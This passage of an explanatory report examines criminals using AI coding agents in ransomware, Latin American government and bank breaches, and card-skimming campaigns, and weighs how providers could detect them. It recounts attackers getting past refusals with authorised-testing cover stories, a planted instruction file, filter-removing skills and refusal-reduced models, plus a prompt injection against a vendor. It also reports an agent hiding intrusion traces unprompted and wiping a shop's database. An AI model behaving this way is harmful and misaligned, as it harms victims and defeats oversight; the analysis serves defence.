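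On 10 September, two weeks after the Reuters story, Anthropic released *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and governments that had misused its models. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which includes the whole period of the Aurora chats. None of its cyber cases matches Aurora or involves Cursor. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical, so a ransomware affiliate who used an agent for routine network work may not have qualified.

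A Russian-speaking group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then change and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian and European government bodies, and Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The case resembles Aurora's malware laboratory, but nothing in it involves ransomware, so it is not evidence that Anthropic acted against Aurora.

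In June, Rafe Pilling of Sophos told Help Net Security that the company had "been in touch with Anthropic regarding our observations". Pilling was answering a question about the laboratory's red-team cover story, but the answer also mentioned other attacks, so it isn't clear how much Sophos told Anthropic about the laboratory. Neither company has reported what Anthropic did with the information. If Sophos made contact around the time it published its findings, the logged chats had already ended, but the affiliate CloudSEK followed was active until July.

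Cursor has changed its promises about customers' data, although nothing connects the change with Aurora. On an older help page, Cursor promised that model providers would never store a customer's code if the customer turned on the Privacy Mode setting. In a later version, it promises only that nobody will train AI models on the code. Cursor gives no reason for the change, but one possible reason is that providers now keep requests to some models for safety checks. Zed, which makes a competing editor, tells customers that its providers retain no data except for certain models, such as those that Anthropic calls "Covered Models".

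### What each company could see

Cursor and Anthropic each had part of the information needed to recognise the attacks. Cursor dealt with the customer and held the account and any payment details. Every request also passed through Cursor's servers, where it assembled the final text for the model. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, this happens even when customers supply their own API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic received the assembled text and returned the model's answer.

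| Information | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account and payment details | Yes | Only if the customer used their own Anthropic key |
| The operator's requests and the output of the agent's commands | Yes | Yes, long enough to answer |
| The same customer's use of other companies' models | Yes | No |
| The same customer's earlier conversations | If Cursor kept them | If Anthropic kept them and could tell that they came from one customer |
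| The encryption program and ransom negotiations on the operator's server | Only if the operator showed them to the agent | Only if the operator showed them to the agent |

How long the text is kept depends on the customer's settings. With Privacy Mode on, most providers have agreed to keep nothing after they respond. Even then, Cursor and the model providers may run risk classifiers, programs that sort conversations by how likely they are to break the rules, and may store flagged conversations to investigate abuse. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store prompts and the user's actions in the editor. Nobody has published which setting Aurora's operators used. The overview is undated, so its terms may differ from those that applied in April.

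Anthropic may have had trouble telling Aurora's operators apart from Cursor's other customers. If all requests for Claude arrive through Cursor's own account, ten attacks by one person would look like ten of the millions of requests from a single client. Cursor could attach an anonymous label to each customer's requests, but it doesn't mention one in its overview.

This division does not apply to some of the other models the group used. Cursor made Composer, so it controlled both the agent and the model. Since August SpaceX has owned Cursor and xAI, and could in principle compare a customer's account with everything that customer sent to either company's models.

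The model provider can therefore judge what a request means better than Cursor can, though Cursor is better placed to identify who is making it. Either could have stopped an individual session. To recognise a series of attacks, they would probably have needed to share information or let Cursor do the monitoring.

### How Anthropic handled earlier cases

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and extort the victims. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the agent explored networks, collected passwords, advised on which data to target and wrote "visually alarming" ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities. It then built an automated screening tool and introduced a faster way to detect similar cases, but did not explain how that method works.

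The same report covered a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic (2025), the seller couldn't have built or fixed the program's main parts without Claude. Anthropic banned that account too, but the ban did not affect copies already sold.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, lists outside partners and public information among the ways they detect misuse. In one of the 2026 cases, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to remove an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. Sophos's message about the laboratory could have started a similar investigation.

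Aurora's use of Cursor was harder for Anthropic to handle than the 2025 Claude Code case. In that case Anthropic ran the agent, supplied the model and dealt directly with the customer, so it could trace the activity to an account and close it without another company's help. Anthropic would generally have needed Cursor's cooperation to do the same to a Cursor customer.

### Refusals

The agent's refusals are the only safeguard that appears in the published Aurora chats. They stopped some requests, but only until the operator restarted the conversation and repeated the cover story.

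Other users have got around refusals by changing the wording. The account in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The same user had Claude score the radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

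More refusals would have slowed Aurora's attempts to crack passwords and relay logins, but not its routine administration work. Defenders would also have had more requests refused.

### Automatic screening

A classifier checks a conversation separately from the model answering it. This helps against cover stories because the provider can train the classifier to ignore claims of permission. Gambit's excerpts include orders such as "Find any working passwords", which a classifier designed to detect stolen access would almost certainly flag.

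It is unknown whether any classifier flagged the sessions. If one did, either nobody cut off the operators' access or they had another account ready, because they kept working with the agent for about six weeks.

Criminals are rare among a coding tool's users, so most of the conversations a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is part of a real intrusion, and a classifier catches 95 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of innocent conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminal ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would be harmless. Blocking them all would interrupt thousands of people's work, and having staff check them would be slow and expose private code to strangers.

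A classifier can work better as a first filter, followed by a more careful check of whatever it flags. The classifier still can't establish consent, for the same reason the model couldn't.

### Linking conversations

Connecting the sessions would probably have helped most in this case. In any one conversation, the agent saw one company's network and a user who claimed to be testing it. But in April and May the same operators targeted ten organisations in several countries, and when the agent refused a request, they often repeated it in a new conversation. That tactic would have been much less effective if the provider had counted refusals on each account.

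Linking also reduces false alarms. In the example above, a one-percent error rate gives an innocent user one chance in a million of setting off the classifier in three particular conversations, while a criminal would set it off in all three about 86 percent of the time (0.95³). That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they aren't for a professional tester, whose ordinary work resembles an attack every day. A consultancy with ten clients would also look suspicious, at least until someone asked to see its contracts.

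Anthropic had already improved its tools for collecting, storing and comparing known signs of a different scheme, after it found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). These signs can link two accounts that seem unrelated, for example if both use the same address or distinctive set of instructions. Aurora's affiliate used the same file names and sequence of steps for every victim, which would have made such a comparison easier.

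Comparing a conversation with last month's requires the provider to keep last month's, which reduces privacy. Many companies turn on Privacy Mode so that their code is not stored on someone else's servers. A provider could keep less, such as a count of refusals and alarms without the text. That would probably be enough to pick out an account like Aurora's for closer attention, though not enough to prove what its user had been doing.

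### Banning accounts

A ban would have interrupted the attacks, perhaps in the middle of one. Cursor could have cut the operators off from every model it offered, while Anthropic could have cut them off only from Claude. The operators later showed that they were willing to use other companies' models.

A ban hurts criminals more when they depend on the model. The ransomware seller of 2025 had little else to rely on. Aurora's operators had public tools and their own scripts, so they could have carried on, though more slowly and less conveniently. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3 percent of the 832 banned accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make tools for attacks. This is more like the group's work in its laboratory than its work in victims' networks, and attackers can still use finished tools after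 a ban.

Criminals can also return by using someone else's account. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who spent a month attacking European political organisations using only stolen API keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Requests made with a stolen key seem to come from its owner, who pays for them and loses service if the provider disables the key. Nothing indicates that Aurora did this, although its affiliate had a tool for collecting passwords saved in browsers.

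Wrongful bans are a bigger problem for honest users than refusals are, because a banned developer may lose their main tool rather than a single answer. A provider therefore needs better evidence to ban someone than to refuse a request, and it needs to offer a quick way to appeal.

### Verifying security professionals

Providers can also reserve the more dangerous work for people whose identity and profession they have checked, through what the September report calls "trusted access programs". An anonymous affiliate in a hurry would probably have failed such a check, or had to steal a tester's identity first.

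Some attackers might pass a check on whether they are security professionals. Anthropic found that one attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. It also investigated a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, one of whom had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A stricter check would ask testers to show the client's permission for each network, which their contracts already record.

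The programmes also attract criminals. A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking sites hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process, and the system exposed the vendor's API keys. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, but every attempt failed.

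Verification shuts out some honest students and independent testers, and it also takes time. A hospital under attack can't wait three days for approval, so verification only helps defenders who complete it in advance.

### Stronger safeguards on stronger models

Anthropic puts its strictest cyber safeguards on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its September report found no malicious cyber activity on either. All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the families that Aurora's operators also used.

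The safeguards may explain much of this. But the two models are also newer, so criminals had less time to misuse them during the period covered, and Anthropic could only count the misuse it found. Many criminals may also not need the newer models. Sonnet 4.5 was good enough for Aurora's operators, who needed a model with a working knowledge of Active Directory that could read error messages.

Anthropic's own cases weaken the usual argument for restricting the strongest models most tightly. According to that argument, these models could make new kinds of attack possible, for example by finding flaws that nobody knows about. Restrictions hinder legitimate users of any model, so it makes sense to accept the most hindrance where the danger is greatest. But the Chinese-speaking group had Claude study network equipment around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen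 possible unknown flaws in a month without Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic also writes that the attacks in its report were of familiar types, but that the amount of labour they take has changed. If so, the harm depends more on how many hours of routine work a model can take over than on how clever it is. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

It would be better to tie safeguards to the task than to apply Fable's restrictions to every model. Those restrictions would affect far more developers, and criminals could move to another company's model, much as Aurora's did for whatever reason. A request to forge a certificate in an administrator's name should get the same check whichever model receives it, and linking an account's conversations works equally well for old and new models.

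### Gambit's view of the contest

Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that AI providers were in an endless contest with users who try to get around their safeguards, and that it would be "a cat-and-mouse game." Gambit sells security, so it has some interest in this view, but Anthropic gives a similar account, in which persistent attackers continually test its defences.

In the Aurora chats, the operators could almost always get past a refusal by reusing the same trick. Providers could therefore make fairly simple improvements, such as keeping track of refusals across conversations. Attackers would adapt by spreading their work over several accounts, but they would then have to obtain and pay for those accounts, and avoid habits that link them. These improvements wouldn't stop the attackers, but they could make attacks harder and more expensive than they were in April.

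### Official reaction

No government, regulator or police force seems to have announced any action over Aurora's use of Cursor by early December. Investigators rarely discuss open cases, so there may be undisclosed inquiries. CloudSEK sent some of its warnings through national response teams, but those teams were helping victims, and their involvement implies nothing about Cursor or Anthropic.

Public catalogues of AI incidents have recorded the case without assigning fault. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* lists Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system involved, which describes only who made the product. The entry also repeats that it is unclear how much the AI contributed to each break-in.

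Reuters also links its story to questions about "rogue" AI agents that Democrats in the US House of Representatives put to Anthropic and OpenAI on 10 August, more than two weeks before the Aurora case became public. The questions concerned agents that had got past limits set by the AI companies running them and escaped from those companies' laboratories. Cursor's agent, by contrast, worked where its user had connected it and mostly did what the user asked. Stronger barriers around a laboratory would not have protected Christeyns or Teckentrup, because the attackers were using a product that anyone could buy.

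## Attacks on governments and banks in Latin America

Other attackers were using AI agents inside victims' networks months before the Aurora case became public. In May 2026, Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* described two such campaigns in Latin America. The security company calls them SHADOW-AETHER-040, which mainly attacked government bodies in Mexico, and SHADOW-AETHER-064, which attacked financial organisations in Brazil.

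The Mexican campaign began in late 2025 and also targeted airlines, retailers and financial companies, some of them in other countries. Like Aurora's operator, the attackers left a control server open to the internet, and Trend Micro found their conversations with an AI agent on it. According to those conversations, the attackers broke into six Mexican government bodies from 27 December to 4 January.

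The evidence for the Brazilian campaign is weaker because Trend Micro had the attackers' scripts and programs but no chats. Some of the scripts contained reasoning about what to do next, which is typical of code that an agent writes during a task.

| | SHADOW-AETHER-040 | SHADOW-AETHER-064 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From late December 2025 to at least mid-February 2026 | From April 2026, or possibly February |
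| Main targets | Mexican government bodies | Brazilian financial organisations |
| Evidence | Chats and files from exposed servers | Attack scripts and programs |
| Models | Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Not identified |
| Attackers' language | Spanish | Portuguese |
| Documented harm | Theft of about 150 gigabytes of data | Theft from victims' databases, amount unknown |
| Provider's response | Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts | None reported |

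### Working through a tunnel

A firewall normally blocks connections from the internet to an organisation's internal computers, but a public web server has to accept them. In both campaigns the attackers broke into vulnerable web servers and left a web shell, a small page that runs whatever instructions the attacker sends. Through this page they installed a program that connected the server back to their own computer. Firewalls often check such outgoing connections less strictly than incoming ones.

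The agent ran outside the victim's network, but this connection tunneled its traffic through the hacked server, so the traffic reached other internal machines as if it came from inside the network. Aurora's agent also worked remotely, mostly through a VPN and with stolen credentials. In the Latin American campaigns, however, agents also helped with the first break-in and the theft of data. Aurora's agent had no reported part in either stage.

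Agents were particularly useful for reading through the files on an organisation's web server. These can contain thousands of lines of code, settings and logs, which may include a database password. Trend Micro found that the agents could pick out such details almost immediately, while a person would have needed much longer. In Brazil, the agent also created new accounts and changed company-wide settings to give them administrator rights.

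The attackers in Mexico kept a folder for each victim, where the agent recorded what it had found and done. A new session could read the folder and continue the work. These notes would preserve passwords and unfinished tasks, but not necessarily earlier refusals.

In the Mexican campaign, the agent's operators gave it tasks and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. Trend Micro also saw some attacks fail because the victims had configured their networks well and the agent could not find a way from the first computer to any others. Stephen Hilt, a researcher at the company, said that AI let the attackers pursue their aims faster and with less manual work (Culafi, 2026, *LatAm Vibe Hackers Generate Custom Hacking Tools on the Fly*).

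### Tools written during an attack

Security software has traditionally recognised malicious programs by their signatures, which are patterns that analysts take from earlier samples. The simplest signature is a hash of the whole file, a short code that changes if any character in the file does. Better signatures match a distinctive piece of code and can still work after small edits, but an analyst needs a sample to write one.

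An agent can write a new tool in a few minutes, so attackers can use a different network scanner on each victim. Security products have no signatures for these new scanners. Skilled attackers have long written their own tools for this reason, but it took them time, and most other attackers used public programs for which security products already have signatures.

The attackers in Mexico used more than 400 custom scripts, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the attack on one victim, the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos studied over 350 files from that attack, most of them AI-written scripts. Claude revised its tools when they failed, and in two days turned a basic program for controlling infected computers into one fit for serious use. Its largest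 script had about 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques.

Trend Micro found nine versions of a tunnelling program called SockTz in the Brazilian campaign and took them as evidence of steady development. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the attackers try all nine on a victim within two hours, probably because the earlier ones had failed to install or connect. As in the Aurora chats, the attackers seem to have made up for a high failure rate by trying again quickly.

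Trend Micro argues that tools written on the spot are harder to detect, but doesn't report how often security software missed them. Both groups also used familiar public tools, which security software can detect by their signatures. Analysts can write a signature for a custom tool too, once attackers reuse it. A program that tries stolen passwords on one server after another is suspicious whoever wrote it, so software that monitors behaviour depends less on signatures. Writing new tools probably does help attackers, but mainly against defenders who rely on signatures alone.

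### The same breach under several names

SHADOW-AETHER-040 is the attack on Mexican government bodies that Gambit Security, which later found Aurora's server, made public in February. Trend Micro noticed that the details in a news report matched its own case exactly, then confirmed the match with the technical traces in a fuller report. The Brazilian campaign is not part of that breach.

Published victim counts differ because they cover different periods. Trend Micro's count of six government bodies covers the first nine days. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) gives a total of nine by mid-February. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), based on files from one of the attacker's servers, also dates the start to 27 December. The campaign therefore lasted about seven weeks. Claims Journal reported in February that it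 had lasted roughly a month, and Live Science later gave two and a half months, perhaps counting from the start of December.

The accounts also differ on who was responsible. Check Point and Oasis describe a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The record contains only 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, few enough for one person to have typed. They led to 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. But several people can share an account, so the number of prompts doesn't show how many attackers there were.

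CloudSEK investigated related attacks in Mexico and attributed them, with medium confidence, to a group known as Mexican Mafia or Pancho Villa, which had been selling and publishing stolen Mexican data since 2024. It cautions that nobody has attributed the breach in Gambit's report to this group. Unit 42 treats the attacks in both reports as one cluster of activity, but does not name the people behind it.

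### What the attackers took

The best-known figure is 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the records can't all belong to different living residents and probably include companies, dead people or duplicates. They may also be less detailed than some headlines implied. If the 150 gigabytes contained only these records, each would average about 770 bytes, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers. Records could be longer if the data was compressed, but the attackers also took other data that would leave less room for them, including 15.5 million vehicle records and the details of 3.6 million property owners.

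The attackers also used Claude to look for the private keys used for Mexico's electronic signatures, according to Thomson Reuters. A thief with someone's key and its password could sign official documents in that person's name. Gambit believed the attackers wanted government employees' identities, but in February it did not know what, if anything, they had done with them.

Two of the alleged victims disputed the account. The national electoral institute told reporters it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected. Check Point Research still includes electoral infrastructure in the breach. Oasis Security names neither body in its list of targets, although that list covers only the files on one server. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.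 However, separate work by Oasis and Trend Micro leaves little doubt that a large breach took place.

The attack on the Monterrey water utility could have had more serious consequences, because Claude directed the attacker towards the utility's industrial equipment. The attacker was apparently after data, and Dragos found that they had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the offices and the industrial equipment. It identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then made lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, without success. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

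### The cover story and the providers' response

The attackers told Claude that they were looking for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. Trend Micro describes the cover story as an authorised red-team exercise. The attackers may have used both stories, each of which implied that the victim had agreed to the attack.

Claude was more suspicious than the agent in the Aurora chats seems to have been. It often refused when a prompt identified the target as a government body. When the attacker told it to delete logs, it replied that such instructions "are red flags", because a genuine bug hunter needs to document the work. Claude could not check who was typing, but the instruction gave it good reason to doubt the attacker's story.

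The attacker then stopped arguing and put a long guide to penetration testing into a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. This file supplied the instructions automatically, whereas Aurora's operators had to repeat their cover story after restarting a conversation. Live Science reports that the attacker took about 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards. Claude still refused some requests after that, but in later sessions it altered files' timestamps to hide the intrusion without being asked, according to Check Point, although it had earlier called this kind of action a red flag.

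A program sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports analyzing it. The attacker then gave these reports to Claude to plan further work. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break the company's rules. That is hard to reconcile with the number of reports, unless the models refused requests about hacking but accepted the analysis because it looked like ordinary office work.

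Anthropic and OpenAI both responded publicly to these attacks, whereas Anthropic and Cursor did not in the Aurora case. Anthropic told Claims Journal's source that it had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It also said it used examples of misuse to improve Claude, and that its newer model, Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse. OpenAI also banned accounts. Neither company said when it did so, so the bans may have come after the attackers had taken most of the data.

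The bans may not have stopped the attacker for long. Unit 42 links the same cluster to an attack on a transport organisation in April, and found the cluster's servers still in use in June. One server hosted a chat program that lets users switch between models from different companies. If this was the same attacker, they were still using AI after losing some accounts.

### Similar methods without a known connection

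Trend Micro at first suspected that one group was behind both campaigns, because the attackers in each used several of the same public tools, sent their agents through the same kind of tunnel, and wrote their own programs for building such tunnels. The company separated the campaigns mainly because the Brazilian scripts and programs contained Portuguese, while the attackers in Mexico worked in Spanish. It describes the relationship between the campaigns as unknown.

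The difference in language is reasonable evidence that separate groups ran the campaigns, but not proof. A model usually writes in its user's language, so the Portuguese text is probably a clue to the user's language even if AI wrote it. But a Spanish speaker and a Portuguese speaker could work together. Unit 42 also treats the campaigns as separate, though it found overlaps in the relay servers they used. The two groups might have rented from the same supplier, or they might have had some contact. The shared public tools are weaker evidence of a connection because many attackers use them, and a model may well recommend the same tools to two attackers who ask it for advice.

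No published evidence connects either campaign with Aurora, whose operators spoke Russian and wanted ransoms. But in each case the attackers gave an agent a route into the victim's network and had it work there remotely. In Mexico and in the Aurora attacks, they also presented the work as authorised testing. They did this long before August, so they could not have taken the idea from the reports about Cursor.

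Aurora's operators could have taken this method from earlier news. The Mexican attacker's use of Claude and the bug-bounty story were public by 25 February, six weeks before the first logged Cursor session on 8 April. Gambit's technical report appeared two days after that session, on 10 April. But the method is also fairly obvious, since attackers only have to combine a coding agent's built-in command line with the VPNs and tunnels they already use to reach victims. By May, Check Point Research had concluded that criminals with different motives, in different parts of the world, were arriving at this arrangement independently.

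## Nearly unattended attacks on online retailers

Aurora's operators supervised their agent fairly closely in April and May. On 22 September, Gambit Security described a different campaign, in which agents did much more of the work on their own. Sela (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers*, reports that one attacker had been using three open-source agent programs against hundreds of online shops since July. The campaign was still running when Gambit published its findings.

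The attacker sought payment card details. Between 10 and 15 September alone, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, including a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline and a large distributor of industrial supplies. Two companies lost the details of at least 600,000 unexpired cards. Gambit pieced this together from the attacker's staging server, a computer that held tools, logs and stolen data.

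### Three programs with different jobs

Strix and Cairn are open-source penetration testing programs, which anyone can download, run and modify. Hermes is an open-source agent that keeps a memory between sessions and writes its own "skills", which are saved instructions for particular tasks. The attacker's copy of Hermes had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks.

| Program | Job | Models | Recorded use |
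|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | Looked for weaknesses | Z.ai's GLM 5.2, then DeepSeek V4 Pro | 146 scans of 138 hosts from 23 to 31 August |
| Cairn | Broke in | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 105 attack projects from 10 to 15 September |
| Hermes | Directed the campaign and took part in attacks | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,951 human prompts in 260 sessions |

Strix ran about three scans at a time, fitting 633 hours of scanning into 195 hours. Some of its reports went to Cairn, which takes a web address and an objective, such as administrator access. Cairn works for hours until it succeeds, runs out of time or someone stops it.

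The attacker typed about 7.5 prompts per session, compared with 32 in the Mexican government attacks. This is only a rough comparison, because sessions can differ a lot in length. Most of the prompts were short instructions in Chinese to start on a target or take a general next step. PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével* notes that the language alone doesn't establish where the attacker came from.

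In a few more specific prompts, the operator asked whether the code on a confirmation page was conspicuous and objected when a script was in the wrong place. The operator seems to have let the agents handle most of the intrusion but paid closer attention to the code that would steal card details.

### How the agents reached the cards

*ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* (Antipov, 2026) describes one attack. A login form passed visitors' text to the database without proper checks, so the agent could extract the database's contents. The agent read the one-time code meant to protect an administrator's login and entered the administration panel. An upload feature there let it run programs on the server. After gaining more privileges, it reached internal systems and found a key that decrypted the stored card numbers.

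These are all familiar kinds of weakness. No one had given the agent a route in advance, so it had to find the weaknesses and work out how to combine them. The routes mostly differed from victim to victim.

The attacker preferred shops that ran custom software, presumably because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. In one case, the attacker loaded 301 possible targets at once and told the agent to look only for serious flaws.

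The agents also installed skimmers, pieces of code on a payment page that copy a customer's card details and send them to the attacker. Unlike a stolen database, which has only past customers' details, a skimmer keeps collecting new ones until someone removes it. It can also capture the card's security code, which shops aren't supposed to keep after a payment.

The agents usually added the skimmer to a file the shop already used, then restored the file's old modification date. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a US wine retailer, a scheduled task put the skimmer back every two minutes after the shop redeployed its site.

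It is unclear how many websites had skimmers, code that steals card details. Sela's summary mentions skimmers on the websites of five companies. But Constantin and Antipov, reporting on Gambit's work, write that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the 27 listed victims and found more than 100 other infected sites. The five may be an earlier count or cover a narrower set of cases.

### What $25 a company means

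If each of the 105 projects had a different target, the attacker compromised about 26 percent of the targets (27 of 105). The figure is rough because 57 of the projects had been deleted before Gambit could study them, and they may have included successes that Gambit missed. "Compromised" covers anything from limited access to the theft of a whole card database.

The $25 figure comes from the attacker's own accounts, in which 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46. The cheapest scan cost $3.13 and the most expensive $79.31. If each of the 105 projects cost $25, the total would be $2,625, or about $97 for each compromised company.

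However, the attacker's average covers scans for weaknesses. The 105 projects were Cairn's attempts to break in, which used a different model, so the full cost of an attack could be higher or lower than $25. The average also leaves out scans that never finished.

The total bill gives another estimate of the cost per site. The attacker had spent $7,005.71 in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account. The agents then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume, so Sela estimates a total of $12,000 to $18,000. Divided among the 119 or more sites where Gambit found skimmers, that is at most about $100 to $150 per site. This assumes that the agents infected all of them, but it is close to the other estimate.

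Both calculations cover only the models. The attacker also needed servers and had to set up the programs and find a way to make money from the cards. "Nearly unattended" describes each attack better than the whole campaign. If each of the 1,951 prompts took five minutes, including the time to read the results, the operator spent about 163 hours on them, or roughly a month of full-time work.

Even at $18,000, the attack would have cost only about three cents for each of the 600,000 card records. The victims' costs are probably far larger, since shops have to investigate and repair their systems and banks have to replace cards.

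### Checking what the agents reported

Gambit used three kinds of evidence to count successful attacks. It found stolen data and the tools for handling it on the attacker's server, and it looked for skimmers on the victims' websites and in records kept by services that scan the web. The websites and scan records don't depend on an agent's description of its own work. If Gambit had only counted the successes that the agents reported, its figures could have been as doubtful as those from the malware laboratory that Sophos investigated.

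For other break-ins, Gambit relied on the agents' claims and attack logs, such as server responses or lists of files an agent had reached. Sela argues that this was reasonable because the team could check a substantial part of the claims, and those were accurate.

That is a good reason to take the other claims seriously, but the ones Gambit could check may not be typical. An outsider can look for a skimmer on a payment page but can't easily check whether an agent had access to an airline's internal systems. Logs can also be misleading, because a web server can return a "success" code with a page that rejects the password, and an agent may mistake this for a successful login.

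The evidence for the card theft is therefore stronger than the evidence for all 27 compromises. Sela allows for a few errors but expects the campaign to be larger than the published figures.

### A cleanup that destroyed a shop's data

At a bicycle retailer, an agent created temporary tables in the shop's database to process stolen information. A table holds one type of record, such as orders or customers. When the agent tried to remove its own tables, it selected the names too broadly and deleted 180 tables. Antipov writes that these included backups made by the shop's administrators.

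The published accounts don't include the rule the agent used, but this could happen if, for example, an agent put the word "copy" in the names of its temporary tables and later deleted every table whose name contained it. The agent would also delete any backups that the shop's staff had named with the same word.

The attacker probably didn't want this to happen. A skimmer only earns money while the shop is taking orders, and missing tables are likely to lead someone to investigate and find the intrusion. The operator's prompts included instructions to remove traces, so the cleanup was meant to avoid attention.

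Some of the destruction was deliberate, though. Hermes had an instruction to delete the original payment data from Magento, a widely used program for running online shops, once the agents had stolen it. Even if the loss of 180 tables was an accident, giving that order to an agent with access to a live database meant accepting a good deal of risk to the victim.

Deleting a retailer's table without keeping a copy could be worse than ransomware in one respect, because the attacker can't return the data even if the retailer pays. Aurora's victims could at least negotiate for a decryption key.

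Agents have caused similar accidents in ordinary use. In April, the founder of the startup PocketOS reported that an agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. According to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the founder blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others. PocketOS had chosen to use an agent and could have limited its access, whereas the bicycle retailer did not choose to use one. The attacker also had little reason to add safeguards for the retailer's data.

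### Who could have stopped the agents

With Strix, Cairn and Hermes, the attacker could run the harness without an account that a company like Cursor could close. The developers of a downloaded program generally can't see what someone does with it or turn it off. Users can also remove safeguards that the developers build in. This attacker gave Hermes a skill for removing its own content filters.

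The attacker still relied on other companies for the models. The requests went through OpenRouter, which could have closed the account, and the companies running the models could have refused or blocked them. OpenRouter was in some ways well placed to notice the campaign, because it handled requests to Anthropic's, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models. But a bill of $7,000 in four weeks is not very suspicious, since a software company could easily spend as much.

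Newer models refused Hermes's requests, so the attacker used Claude Opus 4.6. After the Mexican attacks, Anthropic had said this model had probes that could disrupt misuse. It is unclear whether the probes detected anything here, but they did not stop the attacker from using the model to direct the campaign. Stronger safeguards on new models help less while older models with weaker safeguards remain available. Anthropic could withdraw the older models sooner, although that would inconvenience customers who have built products on them.

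The Chinese models are harder to control because Z.ai and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model or alter it to refuse fewer requests. An attacker who loses an account can therefore rent a server and run one of these models there instead.

### Later campaigns with the same tools

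An attacker did something similar in November. SOCRadar, another security company, found 737,793 card numbers on an exposed server (Paganini, *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). The cards came from three payment processors, which handle card payments for many shops. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the attacker ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies from 17 to 25 November. SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn agents then extracted the cards.

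The attacker first used DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, then switched to a DeepSeek variant described as "refusal-reduced" on a separate server for the last four runs. OpenRouter could not have stopped those runs by closing an account.

Strix's standard instructions also included a claim that the model had full authorisation for the work, so the attackers did not have to write one. The model questioned the job once and then carried on. Honest testers benefit from the same instructions, and an attacker could restore them if Strix removed them.

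About 400,000 of the cards were unexpired, and about 185,000 came with security codes. The reported cost of $3 per target is even lower than in Gambit's case, though it may not include Cairn's part of the work. SOCRadar has not attributed the theft to a known group. Both campaigns used Strix and Cairn, but this is only weak evidence of a connection.

Another campaign began on 25 September, three days after Gambit published its findings. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies*, which summarises a Reuters story from October, describes one operator whose agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online stores. The agents breached sites belonging to over 100 companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they stole any data. The operator could be the attacker Gambit had been following, but no published evidence confirms it.

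Gambit contacted many of the organisations affected by the earlier campaign and took steps to shut down the attacker's servers. It also passed on details of the stolen cards so the banks could be warned. No victim seems to have made a public statement. Press accounts identify the companies only by type of business, so customers of the wine or bicycle retailer cannot tell from them which shop was attacked.

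## Other ransomware crews that used AI agents

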